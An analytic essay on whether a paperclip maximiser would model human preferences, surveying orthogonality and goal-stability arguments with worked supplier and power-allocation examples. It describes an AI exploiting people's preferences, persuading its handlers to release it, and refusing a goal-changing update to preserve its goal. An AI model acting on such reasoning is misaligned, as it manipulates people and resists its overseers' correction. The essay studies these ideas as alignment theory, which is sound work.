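# Would a Paperclip Maximiser Have Any Reason to Model Human Preferences?

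## The paperclip maximiser and what is claimed about it

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to think about what a very intelligent machine would do if its goal had nothing to do with human welfare. Nick Bostrom (2003) described the idea in one sentence of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that it seems "perfectly possible" for such an intellect to have a single arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist any attempt to change it.

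The sentence supports the modest point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom thought people misunderstood superintelligence mainly because they pictured it as a kind of person. He also found it just as plausible that a superintelligence could want only to serve humanity. Later in the same paper he describes how the paperclip case might happen. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

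Bostrom meant the paperclip maximiser as an example, not a forecast. In an interview with Ford, he called it "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures". So the fact that nobody would order such a machine doesn't undermine the thought experiment.

In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (Harris and Yudkowsky, 2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the story differently, and believes he told it first. As he remembers it, somebody had argued that people should not constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever those things create will be worthwhile. He answered that he feared a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. In this version, researchers try to give a system a sensible goal but fail because it is technically hard to make a particular goal stick,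 and the system ends up with an odd one that nobody chose. He regards the popular story, in which the AI in charge of a paperclip factory takes over the universe, as a distortion.

The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* distinguishes outer alignment failure, where people give the AI the wrong goal, from inner alignment failure, where they give it one goal but its internal processes converge on another. The new name, "squiggle maximizer", encourages readers to think of the second kind.

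The two versions may differ in how much the system knows about human preferences. A system that researchers had spent months steering towards some other goal would probably have learned a good deal about what those researchers reward, while one with a mistake in its hand-written goal might not have. But both would rank outcomes by paperclips alone, and the arguments about what the agent has reason to know depend on that ranking.

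### Goals, reasons and predictions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplies most of the vocabulary. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it helps to achieve a final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis, as he argues, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

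A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the maximiser's rule exactly: the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If clip 1 lasts t₁ seconds, clip 2 lasts t₂ seconds and so on, then

U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

and the agent prefers whichever action has the higher expected value of U. Nothing about people appears in the sum. Arbital adds that the agent can be a limited one. It does not have to find the best of all possible actions. It only has to prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. A paperclip maximiser can therefore be ignorant of things, and can do better by learning them.

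Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that an advanced AI would at least behave as if it had a utility function, because otherwise someone could lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The paperclip maximiser does not depend on that argument, since it has a utility function by definition.

The last piece is the world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) keeps the world model strictly separate from the computation of utility. He argued that a paperclip-making mind can learn anything its task requires, and that "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". He also guessed that his opponent had in mind an algorithm, such as reinforcement on neural networks, that does not separate the two cleanly.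 The thought experiment is limited because it assumes a clean separation, which a trained system may not have.

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory, and its utility function counts the clips the factory makes this month. Its fixed budget for steel wire will buy enough for 100,000 clips from Northern Wire or 80,000 from Southern Wire. But Northern often runs short. In the agent's world model, which it built from past orders, Northern has a 70% chance of delivering on time and Southern has a 95% chance. If the delivery is late, the factory makes no clips this month.

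- Northern: 0.70 × 100,000 = 70,000 expected clips
- Southern: 0.95 × 80,000 = 76,000 expected clips

The agent orders from Southern. Its final goal is paperclips, and its reason to deal with Southern is instrumental. It would lose that reason if Southern's lorries started breaking down.

### Representing, using and sharing a preference

Northern's late deliveries are due to how its owner allocates wire. When stock runs low, she first supplies the customers who pay early, and the agent has always paid at the end of the month.

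Suppose its world model now includes her ranking of customers. This gives it a new option of ordering from Northern and paying early. Paying early requires a short loan, and the interest uses up money for 3,000 clips' worth of wire, but it raises the chance of a timely delivery to 95%. The expected output is 0.95 × 97,000 = 92,150 clips, which is 16,150 more than with Southern.

An agent can do several things with a preference like the owner's, and arguments about the paperclip maximiser often go wrong because they fail to distinguish them.

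The agent can *represent* the preference, meaning its world model holds information that predicts how she ranks outcomes. This is all "modelling a preference" will mean here. Such information need not affect what the agent does. It might also be able to predict that she would choose a green van over a white one, and never face a decision in which that matters.

It can *use* the preference in planning, as it does when it works out that early payment will get it more wire. It can also use a preference against the person who holds it. If Southern's salesman is desperate to meet a quarterly sales target, the agent can hold back its order until the last afternoon of the quarter and push him for a lower price.

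Or it can *share* the preference, by giving it weight in its own utility function. Suppose a second factory agent's utility is the number of clips plus 5,000 if the owner gets her money early. Both agents pay her early, so they look the same from the outside. If Northern then installs software that fills orders strictly in the sequence they arrive, every customer has a 95% chance of timely wire regardless of when they pay. Paying late now yields 95,000 expected clips, while paying early still yields 92,150. The first agent immediately stops paying early, but the second continues because early payment adds 5,000 to its utility and reduces expected clips by only 2,850.

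The paperclip maximiser by definition shares no human preferences, but it could still represent and use them. Yudkowsky touches on this distinction in his discussion with Harris, remarking that one can know all there is to know about what is good "and still make paperclips". Keith Henson had expressed the opposite intuition to him in the 2004 exchange, suggesting that a machine that thought about what paperclips are *for* might switch to plastic or start making report covers. Paperclips have that purpose because people want their sheets of paper to stay together. Yudkowsky asked in reply why this human preference should matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Such a mind could understand the purpose of a paperclip and still go on making paperclips in a universe with no paper.

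### The claims

With those distinctions in hand, the remark that a paperclip maximiser "has no need to know what people want" comes apart into at least three claims, each of which would mean more for people than the one before:

1. The agent has no *intrinsic* reason to model human preferences. It attaches no worth to knowing them for its own sake.
2. The agent has no reason *of any kind* to model human preferences.
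3. The agent has no reason to *satisfy* human preferences.

The first claim is true of the factory agent, but the second is false. The agent's utility function counts only clips, so it places no intrinsic value on knowing how Northern's owner ranks her customers. Without that fact in its world model, however, it would go back to Southern and make 16,150 fewer clips in expectation, so it has a strong instrumental reason to keep the fact.

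The 16,150 is the gain to an agent that already has the knowledge. Whether an ignorant agent should spend anything on finding out depends on what the enquiry costs and how likely the answer is to change the order, a calculation whose result economists call the value of information. The factory agent also needs the owner's cooperation. An agent with its own mines and mills, which nobody could obstruct, would have no supplier to please, and something like the second claim might hold for it. A dominant agent, one so powerful that no person or rival can affect whether it reaches its goal, is a much harder case than a factory with a wire shortage.

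Still, the people who made the thought experiment famous described an agent that would have some use for knowledge of people. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would vastly outperform humans at social skills, among other things, and that one running on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it. It is hard to see how it would do that without some idea of what they want. Econlib (2016), an economics website, printed a list of theses about AI, including one that paperclip maximisers would want to gain control of resources and persuade their programmers. An older wording of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a maximiser of roughly human intelligence that might "earn money to buy paperclips", which would require finding out what somebody will pay for.

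Yudkowsky's most compact description of the agent supports the same conclusion. In Harris and Yudkowsky, he describes it using two factual questions: how many paperclips result from a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them. Neither question mentions people, but as long as people can sell wire, withhold it or switch the machine off, the number of paperclips depends partly on what they will do, and therefore on what they want.

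The third claim concerns conduct and does not depend on the second. The agent has good reason to know the salesman's sales target but no reason to help him meet it, so his case is evidence against the second claim but not the third. The owner's case is evidence against both, since the agent gets more clips by giving her what she wants. That sort of reason lasts only while helping produces more clips. Bostrom allows that promoting human welfare could sometimes be the best way for such an agent to reach its goal, but warns that its behaviour would turn sinister as soon as it expected to do better by destroying people.

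### The argument, and how to check it

Written out in full, the case for the three claims runs as follows.

1. A highly capable agent can have paperclips as its only final goal.
2. The agent keeps that goal as it learns more and reflects on what it is doing.
3. A goal that counts only paperclips attaches no worth, for its own sake, to a model of human preferences. *So the agent has no intrinsic reason to model them.*
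4. An agent with no intrinsic reason to model something has a reason to model it only if doing so helps it to reach its final goal.
5. A model of human preferences never helps the agent to get more paperclips. *So it has no reason of any kind to model them.*
6. Knowing what people want does not by itself give the agent a reason to provide it.
7. Giving people what they want never yields more paperclips than the alternatives. *So the agent has no reason to satisfy human preferences.*

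Premises 3 and 4 come close to being true by definition. The second claim depends on premise 5, which is false as worded because it says "never" and a single factory is a counterexample. A defender has to make a narrower claim, perhaps that acquiring the knowledge takes more resources than it brings in, or that the knowledge is useless to an agent nobody can stop. Premise 7 has the same weakness and can be narrowed in the same way. Premises 1, 2 and 6 are claims about what minds can be like, which calculations about wire cannot settle.

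Anyone judging the argument can work through the checks in this order, because if the argument fails an early check, the later questions change or no longer arise.

1. Could a capable agent want only paperclips? If not, there is no agent to ask about.
2. Would the goal last? An agent whose goal changed as it learned might come to value what people want for its own sake, and then even the first claim would fail.
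3. How many extra paperclips would knowledge of human preferences bring, after costs, and what happens to that figure as the agent grows more powerful? Mathematical results about agents, and the record of systems that play games with and against people, offer some test of the answer.
4. Would an agent that had the knowledge be moved by it, or only informed?
5. Would cooperating with people ever yield more paperclips than ignoring them or getting rid of them? This has to cover the people the agent actually deals with, and also some stranger possibilities, such as that the agent is living in a simulation, or that it has something to gain from binding commitments or from agents it will never meet.

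## Checking whether a capable agent could want only paperclips

The case for the three claims assumes that a highly capable agent can have paperclips as its only final goal. The standard defence of this assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom pictures as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point is a possible agent. The thesis is a reply to people who doubt the assumption, often because they feel that wanting something so pointless would be a kind of stupidity.

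That leaves open how common the various agents would be. Many readers misunderstand this because they take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. Bostrom warns that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence, but he expects a simple goal like paperclips to be easier to build in than humanlike values.

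Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence, which covers skill in reaching goals but not the choice of them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought that irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

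If we define intelligence to include having sensible goals, a paperclip maximiser is not intelligent, but it is just as capable. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent able to build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture the energy output of a star, could still build them if we didn't call it intelligent.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals, or the processing power to apply them to its decisions. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis that avoids these exceptions by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.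 The goal of making paperclips passes both tests, since it is short and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

### A possible agent and an efficient one

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips, because making paperclips is a problem that a mind can solve. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and wanting to make paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them.

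Both forms cover only goals that an agent could work towards, which excludes goals like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But Yudkowsky avoids making the thesis true by definition. If agents turned out to have special trouble holding on to any goal except being nice to all sapient life, he would count that against orthogonality.

The premise about paperclips needs only the weak form, because the report's questions make sense as long as one such agent is possible. Whether the strong form is true still affects the answers. If wanting paperclips made an agent worse at planning, it would probably also be worse at predicting people, and would depend on their help for longer.

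Yudkowsky's main argument for the strong form imagines aliens credibly offering people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and do whatever else helped keep production going. Since people could solve the planning problem if they had a reason to, Yudkowsky infers that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could solve it at least as well. The example is good evidence that intelligence can *serve* the goal, but weaker evidence about agents with no other goal. The people in it want the money for ordinary human reasons, and the claim that a mind would work as well without those reasons needs a separate argument.

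### The space of minds, and Hume

An older argument starts from the number of possible minds. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem as different as two people could be but whose brains are nearly identical in structure. All human minds fall within a small part of the range of possible minds, so human motives are a poor guide to the rest. Arbital argues that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that *no* mind has some property has that many chances to be false.

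This supports at most the weak form, and doesn't prove even that. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in a comment on the Arbital article, compared it to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many integers, when a theorem shows that none does. He thought similar theorems probably restrict the goals of very capable minds.

The other old argument comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn any number of facts and acquire no new motive from them. That blocks one objection to orthogonality, that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs with it and those beliefs bring certain motives. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

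- The agent might have a standing desire for paperclips so strong that it overrides any motive its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not require the beliefs that are supposed to motivate by themselves.
- It might be possible to build a powerful optimising system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, and to point that system at any goal.

Each of these protects the weak form. They do less for the strong one. An agent that was clever but somehow missed a whole class of beliefs might pay for that elsewhere, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that it wouldn't. (Whether moral knowledge could change what an agent wants belongs with the question of whether its goal would last.)

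A modern version of Hume's point further supports the strong form. The two questions in Yudkowsky's description of the maximiser are purely factual, so the agent can answer them without deciding what is good. It does have to decide which facts are worth finding out, but according to Arbital it doesn't need curiosity for that. It can study electromagnetism because it expects the knowledge to lead to more paperclips. A critic who thinks the agent would neglect physics is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does, which is hard to maintain if the agent plans at least as well as the critic.

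### A planner with a free slot

The most convincing way to argue for the weak form is to describe such an agent and show where the goal fits in its design. One example is a planner that works in four steps.

1. It lists the policies open to it.
2. For each policy π, its world model gives the probability P(o | π) of each outcome o.
3. It multiplies each probability by the utility U(o) of the outcome and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o).
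4. It carries out the policy with the highest expected utility.

The utility function U enters only at step 3, and any rule that gives outcomes numbers will fit there.

Suppose such a planner has to share out a town's electricity during a shortage. The town has a paperclip factory and a clinic, and many of the factory workers have relatives in the clinic. The world model predicts the following:

- If the factory gets all the power, the clinic treats nobody, and there is an 80% chance that the workers walk out and make no clips. If they stay, they make 50,000.
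- If the factory and the clinic split the power, the clinic treats 20 patients and the chance of a walkout falls to 10%. If the workers stay, they make 30,000 clips.
- If the clinic gets all the power, it treats 36 patients and the factory makes nothing.

| Policy | Expected paperclips | Expected patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All to the factory | 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 | 0 |
| Split | 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000 | 20 |
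| All to the clinic | 0 | 36 |

When the planner's goal is "number of paperclips", it splits the power. If the goal is changed to "number of patients treated", a crude measure of human welfare, the planner sends all the power to the clinic. The world model, including every probability in it, stays the same.

The prediction that the workers would walk out is a prediction about what people want, and it is in the part of the machine that doesn't change. In this example, only the paperclip version needs it. Without it, that version would black out the clinic, expecting 50,000 clips, and get 10,000 on average.

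"Patients treated" is a poor measure of welfare. A good measure would be much longer, but it would still go in the same place in the agent's design.

As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true for agents of this design. But steps 1 and 2 are easy only in a town with three policies, and hopeless in a world with billions. The best-known planner of this general type is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal and that no computer could run. It also accepts a narrower range of goals than Armstrong first thought. In an early draft posted online, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise a function of its own sensory input. One could give it the goal of a high reading on a clip counter, but not the goal of there being many clips, and an agent with the first goal might tamper with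 the counter. Armstrong accepted the correction, and in the published paper he writes of measurable goals paired with a reward signal. A real paperclip maximiser needs a world model that includes paperclips, which the town planner has only because it was given one in the example.

Researchers have also described planners that can rewrite themselves and can be given any utility function. According to Arbital, the best of these designs in early 2017 were far too slow to use, because their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must think people can make these designs efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. It would be strange for efficiency to depend on the goal in this way. Still, his argument mostly shifts the burden of proof,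 and nobody has demonstrated an efficient version.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from impossible machines to agents that could exist. He imagines an AIXI-like being, with unlimited resources and some goal G, that sets out to design a physically possible AI that will pursue G. If it could succeed, then a design for such an AI exists, even though the designer could not. Anyone who denies orthogonality for G has to say that this being would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years to work on the problem, and that a society determined to achieve G directly could not do so effectively. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, and for paperclips he is surely right.

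A society that makes paperclips for a reward still has other final goals, so Armstrong needs a way to turn an instrumental goal into a final one. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and the gun doesn't make them any less intelligent. He suggests putting both roles into one program. A simple part counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the program when the count is too low, and a clever part that wants to avoid punishment does the planning. The program as a whole then pursues paperclips. However, the clever part would have good reason to disable the part that punishes it. Armstrong expects that a humanlike planner would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this is speculation about one kind of mind.

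His argument from oracles avoids the problem. An oracle here is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. If a human-level AI that wants paperclips were connected to one, it could ask what would follow from each action it was considering and take the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working once a system with the wrong goal began asking the questions. Answering such questions seems to me too general a skill to switch off so selectively, since any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of actions. But the pair might be slow, and its plans could be no better than the questions the human-level AI thought to ask. The argument therefore supports the weak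 form well but the strong form only a little.

Armstrong distinguishes two positions an opponent might take. Convergence is the view that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the more modest view that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Convergence is hard to believe, because it has to hold even when the designers know about it and do all they can to prevent it. Armstrong concedes that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, and that his paper makes orthogonality more likely for AIs that people could build but does not prove it. The paperclip maximiser would be impossible only if incompleteness were true and maximising paperclips were among the goals out of reach. It is hard to think of a reason why such a simple and measurable goal would be unreachable.

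### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

A sceptic may suspect that arguments like these prove too much. If there are so many possible minds that some want only paperclips, then presumably some believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody concludes from this that intelligence is independent of being good at arithmetic.

Yudkowsky checks which of his arguments the comparison with arithmetic weakens. It weakens the argument from the number of minds, which applies just as well to bad arithmetic. It also weakens a loose version of Hume's argument. In that version, every preference has some cause inside the mind and a different cause would have produced a different preference, but the same is true of every belief about sums.

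The free-slot construction still works. Suppose the town's planner believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and two lorries arrive at the factory with two pallets of wire each. It plans for five pallets and has four. Its predictions are wrong whether it wants paperclips or healthy patients, because every goal relies on arithmetic. Swapping the utility function, by contrast, left all the predictions unchanged. No obvious design would let a builder choose what an otherwise effective agent believes 2 + 2 equals.

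Geraschenko pressed a better version of the objection, using agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The number of possible minds is as much a reason to think that brilliant agents of this kind exist as to think that brilliant paperclip maximisers do, but defenders of orthogonality generally exclude agents with circular preferences. Geraschenko asked what else they might then have to exclude. He thought the thesis was probably false if it covers every goal that we can't currently rule out. If it covers whatever goals powerful agents can have, it is a tautology. He suspected people of defending the tautology, which is useless, and then relying on the broader claim, which is useful but implausible.

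Yudkowsky admitted that his two opening arguments would prove too much on their own, and said he meant them to loosen the assumption that AIs must want something familiar. He also replied that everything he wanted to infer from orthogonality still follows if circular preferences are impossible. I think that is correct for paperclips, because a rule that counts clips gives every outcome a single number, and preferences that follow that number can't be circular. Geraschenko's complaint is fair against people who use the thesis to predict what real AIs will want, but the premise about paperclips needs only his "true but useless" version.

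### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already objected to Yudkowsky's confidence in the thesis. Readers of the Arbital article could record how probable they thought the thesis was, and Yudkowsky had put it at 99%. Christiano (2015) asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a very dumb search running on a vast amount of computing power. He wrote that 99% "seems clearly crazy" if the thesis also required high efficiency.

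In the discussion that followed, which Arbital preserves, Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated. But even if the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient, he thought 99% confidence in orthogonality was far too high, although he would go as far as "very likely". He wouldn't have been 99% confident even in the version that ignores efficiency.

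He offered several ways in which the strong form might fail:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves. Keeping them all at work on paperclips could take constant effort, and a system that merely wanted to expand its own influence could save some of it.
- Useful algorithms may be best at optimising their own sensory signals, so that redirecting them to things in the outside world uses up a fixed share of the agent's resources.
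- An agent may be unable to do large amounts of general-purpose thinking that is independent of its goal. If so, information about the goal has to be present all through the system, and complicated goals cost more than simple ones.

He didn't claim that any of these was true. His main point was that nobody understood the matter well enough to be so sure. He also said that if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. The third possibility shows why, since a goal that takes one line to state is easy to spread around.

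Christiano then estimated how much a small handicap would matter, thinking of an AI that served human values. Two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies by chance, following a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If one project is 5% less productive to begin with, its chance of winning is

Φ( ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2) ) ≈ 0.48,

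where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the handicap lowers its chances from 50% to about 48%. In the same model, a project that is only half as productive wins about 24% of the time. Christiano added that the disadvantage grows if the race is long enough for luck to average out, or if there are more competitors. A paperclip maximiser with 50% efficiency would fail the strong thesis badly. It would also still be a very dangerous agent, and a very capable one.

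### Intelligence that evolved to serve needs

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the separation between knowledge and values that the free slot relies on. He argues that the two evolved together in living things because both served survival. An animal's eyes pick out food and danger and mostly ignore the background. Its values work as filters that determine what deserves attention, and he thinks language models get similar filters from human writing.

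Without such filters, Heylighen argues, an agent runs into the frame problem: it cannot examine every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, even though chess is simple. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, and then how its remedies interact. If it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have to deal with rust. Heylighen concludes that obsession with one goal would make an agent less flexible and less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

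The arithmetic is a good argument against exhaustive search, but nobody plays chess that way. Even chess programs use rough estimates of which positions look promising, and those estimates are useful because they help to win games. A paperclip maximiser could pay attention to rust in the same way, because rust destroys paperclips. Heylighen argues persuasively that it needs a great many judgements about what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that any of them has to be a final goal. He also points out that chess heuristics don't carry over to other problems and that nobody has a general recipe for relevance, but an agent that maximised human welfare would lack that recipe too.

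His evidence is more relevant to how a mind develops. If a mind gets its sense of what is relevant from evolution, or from learning to imitate people, it may get its values the same way, and separating the two afterwards could take a lot of work. That is a reason to doubt that every method of building AIs leaves the choice of goal open, though Yudkowsky never claimed that every method does.

### Neither independent nor locked together

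Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects the second because even ideal rationality leaves an agent's utility function open. In her view, agents don't divide cleanly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. They have "oblique" parts, which change as the agent gets smarter without all converging on the same point.

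One of her arguments is that an agent's values change with its intelligence. An agent with a small brain can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, so its preferences will be somewhat inconsistent. A cleverer agent will tend to remove the inconsistencies, because others could exploit them through the kind of losing trades that Bales discusses. This is a good objection to the strong form as a claim about all goals at all levels of intelligence. But it gives little reason to doubt that a capable paperclip maximiser is possible, because such an agent's preferences are about as consistent as preferences can be.

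Another argument is that agents with different beliefs and values can make the same choices. Suppose a season is equally likely to be wet or dry. Plan A makes 100 clips if it is wet and 40 if it is dry, while plan B makes 60 and 90. An agent that counts all clips equally expects 70 from A and 75 from B, so it picks B. A second agent thinks the chance of a wet season is two thirds, but gives clips made in a wet season half the weight. It scores A at 46.7 and B at 50, so it also picks B. Its scores are always two thirds of the first agent's, so the two will always agree. Nobody could tell from their choices which one had the odd belief and which had the plain goal. Taylor reasons that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either.

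She applies this argument to Yudkowsky's aliens, too. His readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so he has them imagine believing that aliens will pay for paperclips, and relies on the belief having the same effect as the desire. She objects that people's beliefs about which aliens are honest, or what they will accept as a paperclip, would change as people grew more intelligent. That seems right about the story. But the fact that beliefs and desires can trade places limits what an observer can work out from behaviour, and an engineer who wrote the two parts of the planner separately would know which was which.

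Taylor's argument from ontology (the basic concepts in which an agent describes the world) causes more trouble for paperclips in particular. "Paperclip" is a concept for creatures of about our size and intelligence. An agent that came to describe the world in terms of deeper physics would have to work out which physical arrangements counted as paperclips, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal into new concepts. She says she would change her mind on this argument if someone found one. On how oblique minds are overall, she guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees from being locked together, but admits she isn't sure what question she is answering with that number.

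*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that builds on hers, treats this translation as a constant handicap. Its author grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but predicts that it would tend to lose to rivals that pursued intelligence and power directly, because it would have to keep converting between physics and paperclips. The essay doesn't estimate the size of the handicap, which matters because a 5% handicap barely changes the odds in Christiano's model. One commenter also doubted that competition favours intelligence so reliably, given how well ants have done. The author accepts that a maximiser might gain control before any fitter rival appeared, but expects that staying in control would itself take a great deal of thought.

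## Checking whether learning or reflection would change the goal

Even if a capable agent can start out wanting only paperclips, it might later want something else. The usual argument that it would keep its goal is that an agent judges a proposed change by the goal it already has. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by the number of paperclips each would produce. An agent that wants paperclips will usually produce more of them than one that wants healthy ecosystems, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have.

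Suppose the factory agent expects to make a million clips a year for ten years, and someone offers it a software update that would make it want thumbtacks instead. It predicts that after the update it would spend one more year making clips while it converted the machines. Refusing leads to ten million clips and accepting leads to one million, so it refuses. The updated agent would highly value the nine years of thumbtacks, but the agent making the decision gives thumbtacks no weight.

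In a well-known version of the argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to be killed, and he knows that if he took the pill he would probably kill. He would have no regrets afterwards, but he has to choose beforehand, by the values he holds at that point. Caring about the people he would kill is enough reason to refuse, even if he doesn't care about his own character or about remaining a pacifist.

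The argument assumes that Gandhi knows what the pill does and can refuse it. If someone gives it to him secretly, his values change anyway. A hardware fault could alter a paperclip maximiser's goal in the same way, and the argument shows at most that the agent would have reason to guard against such faults. The argument also covers only final goals. Bostrom expects an agent to change its subgoals constantly as it learns, as the factory agent does when it changes suppliers. He adds that software may have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself. A paperclip maximiser would not object to being deleted if a faster program with the same goal took over.

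Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the assumption behind all this into mathematical form. An agent that can rewrite its own utility function may judge the future by the function it has now, or by whatever function it will have when the future arrives:

- present goal: E[ u₀(s₁) + u₀(s₂) + u₀(s₃) + … ]
- future goals: E[ u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + u₃(s₃) + … ]

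Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and uₜ is the agent's utility function at that time. The paper calls agents of the second kind "hedonistic", since they want to rate their situation highly at every later moment. Such an agent has a reason to give itself an easier goal, such as wanting grains of sand, which it could satisfy at once. The paper also describes "ignorant" agents, which act on their present goal but don't foresee that an action might rewrite it, so they could lose the goal by accident.

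A paperclip maximiser that understands self-modification avoids both problems because its utility function adds up the lifetimes of paperclips over the whole future, regardless of who makes them or what the maker wants by then. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to reach a more general but weaker result. He finds that instrumental rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards keeping those desires.

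### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but doesn't require it to keep those goals. Before the agent abandons a goal, it hasn't yet failed to take the means to it. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it can't be failing to take the means to it. They conclude that the agent isn't irrational at any point.

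In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will stop wanting to do it unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She knows this and doesn't press the button. According to the critic, she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that point and keeping the goal is one of the means to that. The paper's answer is that a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent fails to achieve it only when it is no longer the agent's goal.

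The critic seems right about goals like Marian's. She wants the wall to be blue, whether or not she still cares tomorrow. Another commenter made the same point with paperclips. Two actions each produce ten clips today, but one also changes the agent's goal to cakes. An agent that counts only today's clips will be indifferent between them. If the factory can make ten clips a day for ten days, an agent that counts all of them compares 100 clips with 10 and keeps its goal.

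Southan agrees in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that dropping it is irrational, and doesn't claim that AIs will abandon their goals. The paperclip goal could lapse in this way only if it were a goal like "make paperclips for as long as you want to", which the maximiser's goal is not.

### When changing the goal produces more paperclips

According to the argument for stability, an agent will judge a change to its goal by its present goal, and sometimes it will accept the change. Bostrom lists four factors that could lead an agent to alter its final goals on purpose. One is a preference about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate, which cannot apply to an agent that ranks outcomes by paperclips alone.

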